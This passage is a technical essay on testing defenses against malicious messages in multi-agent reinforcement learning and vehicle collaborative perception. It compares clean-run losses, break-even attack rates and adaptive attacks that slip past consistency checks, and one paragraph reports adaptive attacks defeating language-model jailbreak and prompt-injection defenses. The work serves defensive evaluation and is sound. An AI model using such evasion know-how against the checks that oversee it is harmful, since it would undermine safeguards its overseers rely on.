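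The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that teammates' knowledge overlaps more in the 2025 tasks. For example, soldiers in the same battle often see the same enemies. Messages may also matter less in those tasks, a possibility we can't rule out because Ma and colleagues don't report how the teams perform without communication. Either way, a single figure for the performance AME loses when there is no attack can't represent every task.

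### The cost of taking a median

The median that AME uses for continuous actions is usually less precise than the mean when all the messages are honest. If n teammates report the same quantity with independent, normally distributed errors of variance σ², the variance of their mean is σ²/n. For large n, the variance of their median is

πσ² / (2n),

which is about 57% higher. The typical error is then 25% larger, as if the agent had averaged only 64% of the messages. With five messages, the variance is about 43% higher.

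This penalty applies to AME mainly at k = 1, when each suggestion depends on one message. At k = 2, if the policy's action is roughly proportional to the average of the two values it reads, the agent is in effect taking the median of all pairwise averages. This is the Hodges-Lehmann estimator, and when there are many normally distributed errors, its variance is only about 5% above that of the mean. So a designer who lowers k from 2 to 1 to defend against one more attacker may also lose a good deal of precision.

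The median can also be more accurate than the mean if honest sensors occasionally produce very large errors, in which case switching from the mean to the median could raise the clean score. The effect on reward depends on the task too. A 25% larger error in estimated demand may barely affect a restocking agent's reward, but the same increase in error might make a robot in a narrow aisle hit a shelf.

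### Rejecting honest vehicles to catch more attackers

STTrust, the defense by Lin and colleagues, has three parts. The first compares a teammate's feature map with the receiver's own in the current frame. The second compares the teammate's current detections with its detections in the previous frame, after correcting for motion, and rates them as consistent, mildly inconsistent or strongly inconsistent. The third keeps a history for each vehicle, so repeated problems lower trust in that vehicle and can lead to its suspension.

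The comparison within one frame accepted nearly every honest vehicle but also nearly every attacker. Lin and colleagues then added the other parts and tested each version against the Pretend Benign attack. AP recovery is measured at the 0.7 overlap requirement.

| Version | Attackers rejected | Honest vehicles accepted | AP recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency over time, one threshold | 90.1% | 70.9% | 89.7% |
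| Consistency over time, two thresholds | 80.3% | 95.9% | 72.6% |
| Two thresholds and identity history | 99.9% | 69.7% | 93.5% |

Adding identity history cut the acceptance of honest vehicles by 26 percentage points, yet AP recovery rose by 21 points, because an accepted attacker does much more damage than a missing honest vehicle. In this test, the attacker's messages lowered AP by 0.38, from 0.80 with ideal removal to 0.42. Without the history, one attack in five got through, and AP was about 0.10 below its value with ideal removal. With the history, almost no attacks got through, and AP was only 0.025 below that value, so rejecting 30% of honest vehicles can't have lowered AP by more than 0.025.

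Those rejections lowered the score less than proportionally. The receiver scored 0.57 on its own, and its honest teammates together added 0.23. Losing 30% of that gain would have lowered the score by 0.07, nearly three times the measured shortfall. Overlap between vehicles probably accounts for part of the difference. In MADE's V2X-Sim tests, the first honest teammate added 7.8 points of AP, the second 2.4 and the third 2.1, so a receiver with several teammates can lose one with a fairly small drop in AP.

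In a clean run there are no attacks to catch, so nothing offsets the loss from the extra rejections. If they lower the score by 0.025 there too, adding the history would improve the average score only when attacks occur in more than about a quarter of runs. Lin and colleagues do not report how the three versions score without an attack.

Most of the honest messages lost under complete STTrust are probably rejected because of its stricter rule for each frame, not its identity history. Complete STTrust accepts a message only if the frame is fully consistent, whereas the version with two thresholds seems to reject only strong inconsistencies, so the rule became stricter when the history was added. The version with one threshold has no history and still accepts only 70.9% of honest vehicles, almost the same as the complete defense. The history itself improves attacker rejection from 90.1% to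 99.9% with little further loss of honest messages.

The history reduces performance surprisingly little, given its harsh penalties. One strongly inconsistent frame or two mildly inconsistent ones within the last 11 are enough to suspend a vehicle, which must then send at least four consistent frames in a row. If every honest vehicle failed at random 29% of the time, most would be constantly suspended, so the failures must be concentrated in certain vehicles or periods. If they mostly affect distant vehicles whose detections flicker, that would also help explain why losing those vehicles has little effect on AP.

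STTrust's results with an unreliable radio link show how a tester can trace a loss to one rule. Without lost packets, the defense accepted 72.6% of honest messages. Acceptance fell to 58.3% when the link dropped 10% of packets, 45.3% at 20% and 34.4% at 30%. The consistency check needs the previous frame as well as the current one, so each lost packet should also make the defense discard the next message. If a fraction p of packets is lost at random, both frames arrive with probability (1 − p)². Multiplying 72.6% by this probability gives 58.8%, 46.5% and 35.6%, all within 1.2 percentage points of the measured rates.

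The identity history is unlikely to contribute to this loss, because STTrust leaves a vehicle's trust unchanged when it can't compare two frames. Comparing each message with the last one received, even after a gap, might therefore recover much of the loss. The gain would be at most 0.03 AP, because the shortfall from ideal removal grew from 0.03 without packet loss to between 0.05 and 0.06 with it.

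### How a threshold hides two kinds of error

A defense's threshold can reduce performance if it is set too low or too high. In the CP-Guard test by Hu and colleagues, a threshold of 0.02 let the attacker in, and one of 0.15 kept honest vehicles out. The segmentation score was best at 0.08 and fell steeply at higher thresholds. Between 0.10 and 0.12, it fell from 39.17 to 37.99. That drop of 1.18 points is more than a third of the 3.36 points that a fully honest team adds.

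These scores are averages over several classes, and communication helps some classes much more than others. For vehicles, the receiver scored 47.06 alone and 55.58 with honest teammates. It kept two thirds of that gain at a threshold of 0.08 and less than a fifth at 0.15. Communication raised the pedestrian score by only 0.46 points and slightly lowered the building score. For a designer who cares mostly about detecting other vehicles, the high threshold would be much more harmful than it appears from the average.

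Even at the best threshold, the defended team scores 1.11 points below the fully honest team. Part of this gap comes from losing the attacker's view and the rest from the defense's errors. Separating the two requires an ideal removal run. The tester should also repeat the sweep without an attack. Lowering the threshold can then only let in more honest messages, so the score should level off instead of collapsing. The difference between the two curves shows how much protection each threshold provides relative to the score it loses when there is no attack.

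No fixed threshold will suit every scene. *The Latent Guardian* (2026) argues that defenses based on agreement between outputs adapt poorly to environmental noise and produce many false alarms. An attacker can also cause false rejections without sending anything. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes physical objects that look different from different viewpoints, which makes an honest vehicle disagree with the others and leads the defense to suppress that vehicle.

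### Discounting honest messages

A defense that lowers the weight of doubtful messages avoids some of the harm of wrongly rejecting them. ADMAC, which Yu, Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this for agents that choose from a discrete set of actions. The agent gives each action a preference score based on its own observations and history. It then computes another set of scores from each message, multiplies them by a weight between 0 and 1, and adds them to its own scores. A softmax function turns the totals into action probabilities.

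Suppose an agent's own scores for going left, right and straight are 1, 0 and 0, and one message adds 2 to the score for going right. At full weight, the totals are 1, 2 and 0, and the agent goes right with 67% probability. That probability drops to 33% at a weight of 0.3 and 21% at a weight of zero. Yu and colleagues prove that raising a message's weight always raises the probability of the action whose score the message increases most. If only one agent has seen something relevant, its message can therefore decide the action by adding enough to that action's score. AME's vote often prevents this.

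The weights come from a reliability estimator, a classifier that takes the message and the agent's own observation and history as input. Yu and colleagues trained it on about 300,000 examples, some with random or adversarial changes. They labeled a message reliable if it favored the action the agent would most likely have chosen with no corrupted messages. A corrupted message can therefore be labeled reliable if it still favors that action, and an honest one can be labeled unreliable if it favors a different one.

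ADMAC's network and estimator are easy to test separately because setting every weight to 1 switches the estimator off. Yu and colleagues compared TarMAC, which has no defense, with ADMAC's network alone, the complete ADMAC, and ADMAC with an ideal estimator that always classifies messages correctly. In the attacked runs, each message had a 30% chance of corruption. The network alone gave a little protection in some cases, adding the estimator gave much more, and the ideal estimator did best. The gap between the real and ideal estimators was smaller where the real one was more accurate, so better classification should improve the defense further.

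The ideal estimator differs from ideal removal because it is given which messages meet the labeling rule, not who sent them. To measure how much the real estimator reduces performance when there is no attack, the tester also has to run both estimators without one.

In Predator Prey, where five agents search a grid for a target, the complete ADMAC system finished faster than TarMAC even without an attack. Yu and colleagues credit the network architecture, but that gain could hide a loss caused by ADMAC's estimator. If the new network saved two steps and the estimator's mistakes added one, ADMAC would still finish one step sooner than TarMAC. Comparing ADMAC with and without its estimator in runs without an attack would measure the loss.

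Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages are likely to carry unique information, because the agent then has little basis for judging them. Any estimator in that position must either trust such messages, which helps attackers, or discount them, which lowers performance when everyone is honest. Discounting an honest message does less harm than discarding it, but a correct warning given a weight of 0.3 may still fail to change what the agent does.

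### Repairing messages and training against attacks

Ma and colleagues also tested the filter by Xue and colleagues, which rewrites suspicious messages and should leave honest ones unchanged. In clean runs, it lowered the win rate in six of eight cases, by 0.3 to 2.5 points, and raised it slightly in the other two. Ma and colleagues attribute the loss in the StarCraft task to the filter altering correct messages. A tester could check this by letting the filter flag messages but not change them, and seeing whether the loss disappears.

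The effect of adversarial training is harder to isolate because testers can't switch it off afterward. Any performance lost when there are no attacks comes from the policy itself, which may have learned to rely less on messages or to act more cautiously. To measure this loss, the tester needs to train a second team without attacks, using the same architecture, seeds and number of training steps.

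The older evidence mostly suggests that the loss is small. In 2024, Yu and colleagues ran tests with five trained teams per setting and 500 episodes each. Adversarial training performed slightly worse than TarMAC without an attack but better under strong attacks. They call this trade-off inevitable, and Hu and colleagues also warn that such training often lowers accuracy.

More recent results show that the loss isn't inevitable. Ma and colleagues' own method, DMAC, trains an adversary to find the communication links a team depends on most and block them, and then retrains the team against it. The clean win rate rose in every case:

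| Task | T2MAC before | T2MAC after | I2C before | I2C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 81.2% | 83.7% | 76.9% | 79.4% |
| Cooperative Navigation | 87.4% | 89.5% | 80.1% | 83.6% |
| Traffic Junction | 91.7% | 93.8% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| Predator Prey | 88.6% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 88.1% |

The retrained teams also did much better under attack. With T2MAC in StarCraft, the win rate against an attacker trained with reinforcement learning rose from 27.8% to 60.4%. On these figures, DMAC loses no performance when there is no attack, and its break-even attack rate is zero.

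One reason may be that DMAC's adversary blocks messages and doesn't falsify them. A team trained with false messages can learn to distrust all messages, but if messages are only blocked, the team still has good reason to use those that arrive. The original teams also relied heavily on a few links, with 30% of T2MAC's links carrying nearly 70% of its communication. Retraining pushed them to use the others, which could help even without an attack.

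The extra training may also account for some of the improvement. Ma and colleagues compare each team before and after retraining, so the retrained team has had more practice. If another team trained for the same additional time without the adversary and reached 86% with I2C in Predator Prey, only about 2 of the 5.7 points gained there would be due to DMAC. If that team reached 90%, the adversary would have reduced clean performance by about 2 points.

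## Testing the defense against attackers who know it

A defense can preserve performance when there is no attack and still give no protection against a particular attack. *Pretend Benign* (2025), which introduced the attack of that name, reports results for ROBOSAC on V2V4Real, the real-road dataset with two vehicles. Without an attack, the receiver's AP at the 0.5 overlap requirement was 0.55 with or without ROBOSAC. ROBOSAC also rejected three older attacks every time, which kept AP at 0.49. But the Pretend Benign attack passed ROBOSAC's test 98% of the time and cut AP to 0.15, the same as with no defense.

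The older attacks cut the undefended receiver's AP to between 0.07 and 0.12. A tester who ran only those attacks would have thought that ROBOSAC saved about 0.4 AP with no drawback.

Testing with a weak attack also underestimates the break-even rate. In the earlier ROBOSAC example, the defense lost 3.3 points without an attack and gained 37.6 under attack, which gave a break-even rate of 8%. If a better attack reduced the gain to 10 points, the rate would rise to 3.3 / (3.3 + 10), or 25%. With a gain of 1 point, it would be 77%.

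### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

An adaptive attack is designed or trained against the defense being tested, while a fixed attack stays the same whatever the defense. Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC in 2023 with three fixed attacks. The attackers had full access to the object detector but tried only to maximize detection errors, and ROBOSAC's test is good at catching the large changes this causes. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a future attack might do serious harm while changing the results too little to fail the test, but they knew of no such attack at the time. Pretend Benign, an attack of this kind, appeared two years later.

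Designers in other areas of machine learning have made the same mistake. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. The designers of those defenses had tried adaptive attacks, but not thoroughly enough. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers must tune the attack to each defense.

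Five years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in defenses for language models (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). They tested 12 defenses meant to stop users from getting harmful answers or to stop outsiders from hijacking the model with hidden instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the papers introducing those defenses had reported success rates near zero. Against two defenses, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

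Those percentages don't apply to language models, which differ from teams of vehicles. The reason for the failures still applies, because a fixed test measures only whether a defense stops attacks its designer already knew about.

### What the attacker knows

Testers should first state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Both points come from the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). For a team, testers should also state whether the attacker can read honest teammates' messages.

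Attackers in the vehicle studies usually know the receiver's detector. This assumption is reasonable for cars that share feature maps, because they normally use the same network to produce and combine the maps. A compromised car therefore already has a copy of that network, as Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*.

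Keeping the detector secret may not help much. In OPV2V tests by Lin and colleagues, an attacker with full knowledge of the receiver's detector cut an undefended team's AP from 0.91 to 0.53. Lin and colleagues also built two versions of Pretend Benign that need neither access to the detector nor feedback from it, and these cut AP to 0.65 and 0.61. ROBOSAC recovered none of the AP lost to any of the three attacks.

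The attacker's access to other vehicles' messages made a bigger difference. Lin and colleagues tested the faster of the two new versions against FLD, a stricter consistency check from the 2025 paper. When the attacker could read all the teammates' messages, it passed the check 98% of the time and AP was 0.61. When it had only its own observations and the vehicles' relative positions, it passed 37% of the time and AP was 0.82. Restricting who can read each message might therefore help, although an attack designed for that restriction could do better.

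### Training an attacker against the finished team

In their 2022 tests of AME, Sun and colleagues went further than most by using reinforcement learning to train attackers to minimize the victim's reward. They also ran simpler attacks for comparison, which sent random messages in FoodCollector and rearranged or inverted the demand reports in InventoryManager.

The learned attackers drastically lowered the rewards of undefended agents and adversarially trained agents, although the latter had trained against learned attackers that controlled two messages. AME's reward with one or two corrupted messages stayed close to its reward without an attack.

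The failure of adversarial training is a good reason to train a new attacker after the defended team has finished training. Otherwise, the test may show only that the team can handle the attackers it faced during training. The new attacker also has to train against the whole defended system, including any filter or vote, because an attack may work on the policy alone but not on the whole system, or the reverse.

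The attacker should aim to lower reward, not just change the victim's actions. Standen and colleagues explain that a well-trained agent often has several good actions available, so an attack can change its choice without doing much harm. They also compared selecting messages at random with selecting those most likely to affect the victim. The targeted method did about as much damage as random selection, or more, in almost every scenario, so tests that corrupt random messages can understate the risk. Across all their methods for choosing messages, victims and moments, attacks improved in only half of 30 scenarios, so a tester should try several methods.

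An attacker can also fail because its training went badly. AME makes this more likely, since changing one message often doesn't change the outcome of the vote, so the attacker learns little about how to improve. The 2019 checklist includes ways to detect a faulty attack. An attack that improves its message over many steps should beat one that takes a single step, and an adaptive attack should beat every fixed one.

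Another check is to remove all limits on the attacker and have it corrupt every message. The defended team's score should then fall to about the level of a silent team or lower. If it stays near the clean score, either the attack is faulty or the team made little use of its messages.

The tester should add attackers one at a time between the assumed budget and that extreme, going further than the tests of AME, which added only one. This shows whether a wrong guess about the number of attackers would lower performance slightly or make it collapse. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of attackers, STTrust fell further behind ideal removal but stayed ahead of the other defenses they tested.

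### Attacks that pass the acceptance test

Pretend Benign exploits verification asymmetry, so it can do damage without failing the defense's test. On V2V4Real, it also passed FLD 83% of the time, and AP fell to 0.22.

At the 0.5 overlap requirement, this attack harmed the undefended receiver slightly less than the older attacks did. A tester who chose the attack that did the most damage without a defense would have picked one that ROBOSAC always rejects. Testers should instead search for the most harmful message that the defense will accept.

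In V2V4Real, the receiver has only one teammate, so once the attacker gets past the defense, the defended and undefended receivers use the same messages and get the same score. In a larger team, the defended receiver can score lower than the undefended one, as in the 2026 test where AP was 0.46 with ROBOSAC and 0.62 without it.

When a defense compares the receiver's results with and without a message, an attacker can pass more easily than an honest teammate. Suppose the receiver sees six cars. An honest truck adds four hidden ones, so the two results share six of ten cars. An attacker keeps the six visible cars and adds one fake, so the results share six of seven. A threshold between those two ratios would reject the truck and accept the attacker.

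If a defense removes honest teammates but keeps the attacker, the attacker's message becomes more influential. Suppose the receiver averages its own feature map with those of five teammates, one of them an attacker. The attacker supplies one sixth of the result, but this rises to one third if the defense keeps only the attacker and one honest teammate. The receiver also loses honest information that might have contradicted the false data.

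The 2025 paper contains more examples of this reversal. In six tests on OPV2V, the attacker prepared its messages using a different model from the receiver's. Compared with no defense, ROBOSAC lowered AP in four tests and made no difference in the other two. One receiver had a clean AP of 0.83 at the 0.7 overlap requirement. Two attacks lowered this to 0.69 and 0.72 without a defense, and both lowered it to 0.61 with ROBOSAC. Because the defended score was the same for both attacks, most of the extra loss probably came from discarding honest messages. If so, ROBOSAC would also greatly lower this receiver's AP when there is no attack.

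ROBOSAC also helped in some cases where it accepted the attacker. With two other detectors in the 2026 tests, it raised AP from 0.16 to 0.48 and from 0.21 to 0.48, although it accepted the attacker about 98% of the time. One possible explanation is that the attacker's message, optimized for a receiver that uses every teammate, worked less well on one that used a smaller group. An attacker that took ROBOSAC into account might remove much of this benefit.

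### Finding the worst result

Comparing both teams under the same attack shows how well the defense handles that attack. But a real attacker can choose its attack, and the best one may depend on the defense. A second comparison should give the attacker the same knowledge and resources against each team and report each team's lowest score.

On V2V4Real, the lowest AP at the 0.5 overlap requirement was 0.07 without a defense and 0.15 with ROBOSAC. By this measure, ROBOSAC improved AP by 0.08, compared with about 0.4 against the older attacks and zero against Pretend Benign.

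The next table gives the lowest AP at the 0.5 overlap requirement in the OPV2V tests by Lin and colleagues, under Pretend Benign and its two later versions. The first name in each row is the object detector, PointPillars or SECOND, and the other is the method that combines the vehicles' feature maps.

| Detector and fusion method | No defense | ROBOSAC | STTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, V2VNet | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
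| PointPillars, AttFusion | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| PointPillars, F-Cooper | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| SECOND, V2VNet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| SECOND, AttFusion | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| SECOND, F-Cooper | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

ROBOSAC made no difference in three cases, helped in two and did harm in one. STTrust's lowest score, 0.82, came against the faster of the two later versions of Pretend Benign, even though the original was the most damaging attack on an undefended team with the same detector. Without a defense, AP was 0.49 under the original and 0.57 under the faster version. With STTrust, AP under the original was 0.91.

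The STTrust scores may still be too high, because Lin and colleagues did not design any of these attacks to pass STTrust's checks over time. Earlier, a clean performance loss of 0.11 and a benefit of 0.45 gave STTrust a break-even rate of 20%. If an attack aimed at STTrust lowered its score by another 0.20, the benefit would fall to 0.25 and the break-even rate would rise to 31%.

### An attack that chooses its time and place

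Tao and colleagues built an adaptive attack called MVIG, which learns when and where a false or missing object is least likely to be detected. They tested it on four defenses, including GCP and CP-Guard, which their own group had developed. In the fourth, CAD, vehicles exchange maps of which areas are free, occupied or out of view. The tests used short simulated scenes with three to five vehicles. The table shows the percentage of single-frame attacks each defense stopped.

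| Attack | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | GCP | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic feature-map attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blind area confusion | 23.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 | 90.5 |
| RC, adding an object | 12.0 | 18.1 | 12.2 | 83.5 |
| RC, hiding an object | 14.2 | 21.4 | 15.0 | 90.1 |
| MVIG, adding an object | 14.8 | 17.2 | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| MVIG, hiding an object | 12.2 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 78.2 |

All four defenses look perfect against the basic attack. The first three stop fewer than a quarter of the RC attacks, which were already known, and MVIG makes little further difference to them. MVIG is slightly less effective than RC at adding an object against ROBOSAC and GCP. According to the 2019 checklist, this is a sign that a stronger adaptive attack may exist. It is also why testers should report a defense's lowest result, not just its result against the newest attack.

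MVIG weakened CAD much more, which stopped 83.5% of RC's false objects but only 32.0% of MVIG's. The maps that CAD's vehicles use to check one another also reach any compromised vehicle and show it which areas no other vehicle can see. A defense that shares more evidence may therefore work very well against fixed attacks but lose much of that advantage once the attacker uses the evidence too.

Moving CAD's threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Tao and colleagues measured how well CAD separated honest from malicious messages across all thresholds, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For attacks lasting several frames, CAD scored 0.77 against MVIG and 0.85 to 0.91 against the other attacks.

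CAD stopped only 14.8% of attacks, compared with the earlier figure of 32.0%, when Tao and colleagues let MVIG place a false object within an area 50 meters across. The area was 20 meters across in the main tests. However, a false object farther from the victim may affect its driving less. CAD did better against longer attacks, stopping 63.2% of those that continued for three more frames. A fair summary of CAD's results should therefore include the size of the attack area and the length of the attack.

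An attacker can also raise its success rate by attacking less often. When Tao and colleagues removed the rule that ends an attack once conditions become unfavorable, CAD stopped 85.3% of the attempts to add an object. The break-even formula treats the attack rate and the damage per attack as separate quantities, but a patient attacker can lower the first to increase the second. Testers should therefore record how often the attacker chose to act.

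MVIG also shows a weakness in AP as a measure of protection. Adding one false object lowered an undefended team's AP by only 1.8 points, compared with 62.7 for the basic attack. Even a perfect defense could recover no more than about 1.8 points, so if it lowered AP by 3.3 points when there was no attack, its break-even rate would be 65%. But a single false car just ahead could make the receiver brake hard. For attacks on individual objects, the tester should also measure how often the attack succeeds or how it affects driving.

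### Turning a defense against honest vehicles

Some attacks work only because the team has a defense. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* tests an attack that uses a misleading physical object, which a targeted honest vehicle tends to miss while others detect it. The defense therefore lowers its trust in the honest vehicle.

These results come from OPV2V with the PointPillars detector and the object that worked best against MATE and MADE. AP uses the 0.5 overlap requirement. A vehicle counts as suppressed if MATE's trust score for it falls below a threshold, MADE excludes it, or LUCIA reduces its weight to less than 10%.

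| Defense | Honest vehicle suppressed, no attack | Suppressed, with the object | AP, no attack | AP, with the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 12.9% | 87.8% | 87.1 | 83.0 |
| MADE | 9.9% | 52.1% | 87.4 | 81.6 |
| LUCIA | 31.7% | 32.9% | 80.8 | 74.8 |

How often a defense suppresses a vehicle is a poor predictor of how much AP is lost. LUCIA had the largest drop in AP, although it suppressed the vehicle barely more often than before. Without an attack, the undefended team scored 88.6 AP with the same detector and fusion method as MADE and LUCIA, so MADE lowered AP by 1.2 points and LUCIA by 7.8.

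Some of the lost AP may come from the object itself, which is hard to detect, rather than from the defense. Running the undefended team with the object in place would separate the two effects. The clean tests set a limit on the harm from losing the vehicle. Excluding it from every frame lowered AP by 10.6 points in the setting used for MADE and LUCIA, and by 4.8 points with a different detector. An attacker who picked favorable scenes could cause larger losses than these averages, up to 13 points.

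ROBOSAC mostly resisted this attack because it compares whole scenes, and one disputed object rarely changes the result enough to matter. For the same reason, it misses small fabrications, as it did in the MVIG tests. A defense that reacts to one suspicious object catches more of these fabrications, but an attacker can more easily use it against an honest vehicle.

The break-even calculation can include both kinds of attack. Suppose a defense loses 1 point when there is no attack, saves 30 points when someone sends false messages, and loses 6 points when someone poisons trust. With false messages alone, the break-even rate is 1 / 31, or about 3%. If trust poisoning is equally common, each kind of attack must occur in almost 4% of runs before the defense has a net benefit. If trust poisoning is five times as common, its losses cancel the savings, and the defense has no net benefit at any attack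 rate.

The paper also proposes a partial fix, TrustReflect. Each vehicle runs the defense's check on its own perception and marks disputed areas, which the defense then ignores when calculating trust. This cut successful attacks by 35% to 100%. With LUCIA, it also raised the clean score by 2.1 points, so a fix for an attack can also reduce the performance a defense loses when there is no attack. With MADE, it reduced suppression from 52.1% to 9.2% but recovered only 1.7 of the 5.8 lost points, which suggests that much of that loss came from the object itself.

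However, TrustReflect introduces a new vulnerability, because a compromised vehicle could avoid losing trust by marking the areas it has tampered with. The paper's threat model excludes such an attacker, so a tester would need a new adaptive attack to evaluate the repaired defense.

### What a certificate settles

An attack gives only an upper bound on a defense's strength, because a better attack might exist. A certificate gives a lower bound, and the real strength lies between the two.

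AME's guarantee holds even against cleverer attackers than the ones Sun and colleagues trained, but the range between the two limits may be wide. With discrete actions, a tester can narrow that range by recording how often the winning action has enough votes during attacked runs. With continuous actions, how much the honest suggestions differ in their effects determines the guarantee, and Sun and colleagues note that this difference can be estimated during training.

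ROBOSAC's 99% chance of finding an honest group assumes that the consistency test can tell such a group from one containing an attacker, so it is not a guarantee of this kind. Pretend Benign breaks that assumption, but the calculation still gives 99%.

AME's certificate also covers only up to a set number of corrupted messages, whatever their cause. If one misleading object fools three honest vehicles, three messages are wrong, and a certificate with a limit of two doesn't cover them, even though nobody has hacked a vehicle.

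The certificate also doesn't directly cover the whole team. Sun and colleagues derive the continuous-action guarantee for one agent whose teammates follow fixed policies. An attacker who misleads several agents at once can change how those teammates behave, and so change the task each agent faces. This makes no difference in FoodCollector or InventoryManager, where one agent's actions don't affect another's reward. It could matter a lot in traffic, so testers should also attack several receivers at once and measure the whole team's score.

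## Checking published results for missing comparisons

Few papers report all three scores needed to calculate the share of gain lost: the undefended clean score, the defended clean score, and the silent team's score. The next table covers eleven papers that proposed defenses between 2020 and 2026, five on reinforcement learning and six on shared perception. In the table, R-MACRL is the message-repairing defense by Xue and colleagues, and CP-Guard+ is a detector that Hu and colleagues trained to recognize malicious feature maps.

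| Defense | Undefended clean run | Defended clean run | No-communication run | Ideal removal | Told the attacker budget | Adaptive attack | Whose score | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process filter, 2020 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, in one task | yes | team, honest agents, attacker | apparently 1 |
| AME, 2022 | yes | yes | yes | ? | yes | yes | attacked agent | 5 |
| R-MACRL, 2022 | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | team | 5 |
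| ADMAC, 2024 | yes, with another network | yes | no | partly | no | ? | team | 5 |
| DMAC, 2025 | yes | yes | no | no | no | ? | team | ? |
| ROBOSAC, 2023 | yes | no | yes | no | yes, in the main tests | no | team, one vehicle | one scene |
| MADE, 2023 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | ? | ? |
| CP-Guard+, 2025 | yes | no | no | no | no | no | one vehicle | not stated |
| CP-uniGuard, segmentation, 2025 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | receiver | ? |
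| STTrust, 2026 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | receiver | ? |
| *All Vehicles Can Lie*, 2026 | yes | no | yes | ? | no | ? | ? | ? |

A question mark means the entry is undetermined. ADMAC is marked "partly" for ideal removal because Yu and colleagues tested an ideal estimator, which is similar to ideal removal but not the same.

All eleven papers report the undefended team's clean score, but only five report the defended team's, and seven include a run without communication. Only the papers on the Gaussian-process filter, AME and MADE have all three. The AME paper shows its results in graphs, so readers can calculate the exact share of the gain from communication that the defense loses only for the Gaussian-process filter and MADE.

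The reinforcement learning and perception papers leave out different runs. Four of the five reinforcement learning papers tested the defended team without an attack, but only two included a silent team. Five of the six perception papers scored a vehicle on its own, but only the MADE paper tested the defense without an attack. Each field's habits probably explain the difference. Perception researchers treat a lone vehicle as the minimum that sharing has to beat, while reinforcement learning researchers often plot results against the attack rate, starting from zero.

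Newer papers aren't more complete. Of the five from 2025 and 2026, only the DMAC paper includes results for a defended team without an attack, and it has none for a team that doesn't communicate.

These papers are not a random sample, and the same group wrote two of them (CP-Guard+ and CP-uniGuard). Even if the sample were random, finding that six of eleven papers lack a defended clean run would be consistent with anywhere from 23% to 83% of all papers lacking one. The contrast between the two communities could also be chance. If the five defended clean runs were distributed at random among the eleven papers, at least four would fall among the reinforcement learning papers about 7% of the time. The table shows that prominent papers have these gaps, but not how common the gaps are.

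### One paper, line by line

Mitchell and colleagues come closest to a complete test. In their coverage task, six agents try to visit every free cell of a grid with obstacles as quickly as possible. In the attacked runs, one agent is selfish and sends misleading messages so that it can cover more cells. The "naive" version of this agent was trained without the filter, and the "omniscient" version was trained against it.

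Each score is the percentage of free cells the team as a whole has visited after 58 steps, about the time a perfect team would need to visit them all.

| Run | No filter | Gaussian-process filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 71.9 | 70.4 | 50.9 |
| Naive attacker | 44.5 | 64.9 | 55.9 |
| Omniscient attacker | 52.6 | 56.5 | not reported |
| All honest, no messages | 45.9 | | |

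The first check is whether the clean runs compare like with like, and they do, because the same trained team ran with the filter on and off. Turning the filter on lowered the clean score by 1.5 points, from 71.9 to 70.4. The filter also needs a special message encoder, which could have lowered both scores, but a team trained without it scored 70.8, so the encoder did no apparent harm.

The communication gain is 71.9 − 45.9 = 26.0 points, so the Gaussian-process filter loses 6% of it. The median filter, which takes the median of the messages instead of their sum, loses 21.0 points, or 81% of the gain. Mitchell and colleagues explain that the median removes most honest messages along with the false ones.

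The silent run is less reliable. It appears to use a team that was trained with messages but tested without them, and it scored barely above agents that moved at random with a preference for unvisited cells (44.7). A team trained without messages would probably do better. If it scored 60, the gain from communication would shrink to 11.9 points, and the share of that gain lost to the filter would double to 13%.

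The time of measurement matters even more. Mitchell and colleagues also scored the teams after 345 steps. By then, each agent had covered an average of 16.4% of the cells, whether the team used no filter, the Gaussian-process filter or the median filter. With no messages, the average was 16.3%. Every team had visited about 98% of the grid. If the paper had included only this later score, the median filter would have appeared not to reduce performance.

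Each average comes from 100 episodes with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the 1.5-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 points either way. The loss in clean performance could therefore be zero or as much as 3.4 points. Each model seems to have been trained only once, and the interval doesn't include the variation that other seeds would add.

The paper has no ideal removal run, but its separate scores for honest agents and the attacker allow a rough estimate of what one would show. In a clean run without the filter, each agent covers 12.0% of the cells. With the filter on, the naive attacker covers 8.6%. If perfect filtering let the five honest agents cover as much as they do in the clean run, the team would reach 5 × 12.0 + 8.6 = 68.6%. Recovery under the naive attack is then (64.9 − 44.5) / (68.6 − 44.5), or 85%. Using the clean score as the target would give only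 74%, because it would also count the loss caused by the attacker's movement, which filtering its messages can't recover.

The omniscient attacker raises the break-even rate from 7% to 28%. The filter gains 20.4 points against the naive attacker, which gives a rate of 1.5 / 21.9, but only 3.9 points against the omniscient attacker, which gives 1.5 / 5.4. If the attacker can choose the better method against each team, the results are 44.5 without the filter and 56.5 with it, and the rate is 11%.

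An attacker trained only to keep cells unvisited could do more harm than the selfish agent, which was trained to cover cells itself and so adds to the team's total. The selfish agent's training also penalized messages that differed too much from normal ones, which may have limited the harm it did.

The last check is what the defense knew in advance. In a separate classification task with eight agents, the filter needed a maximum number of attackers:

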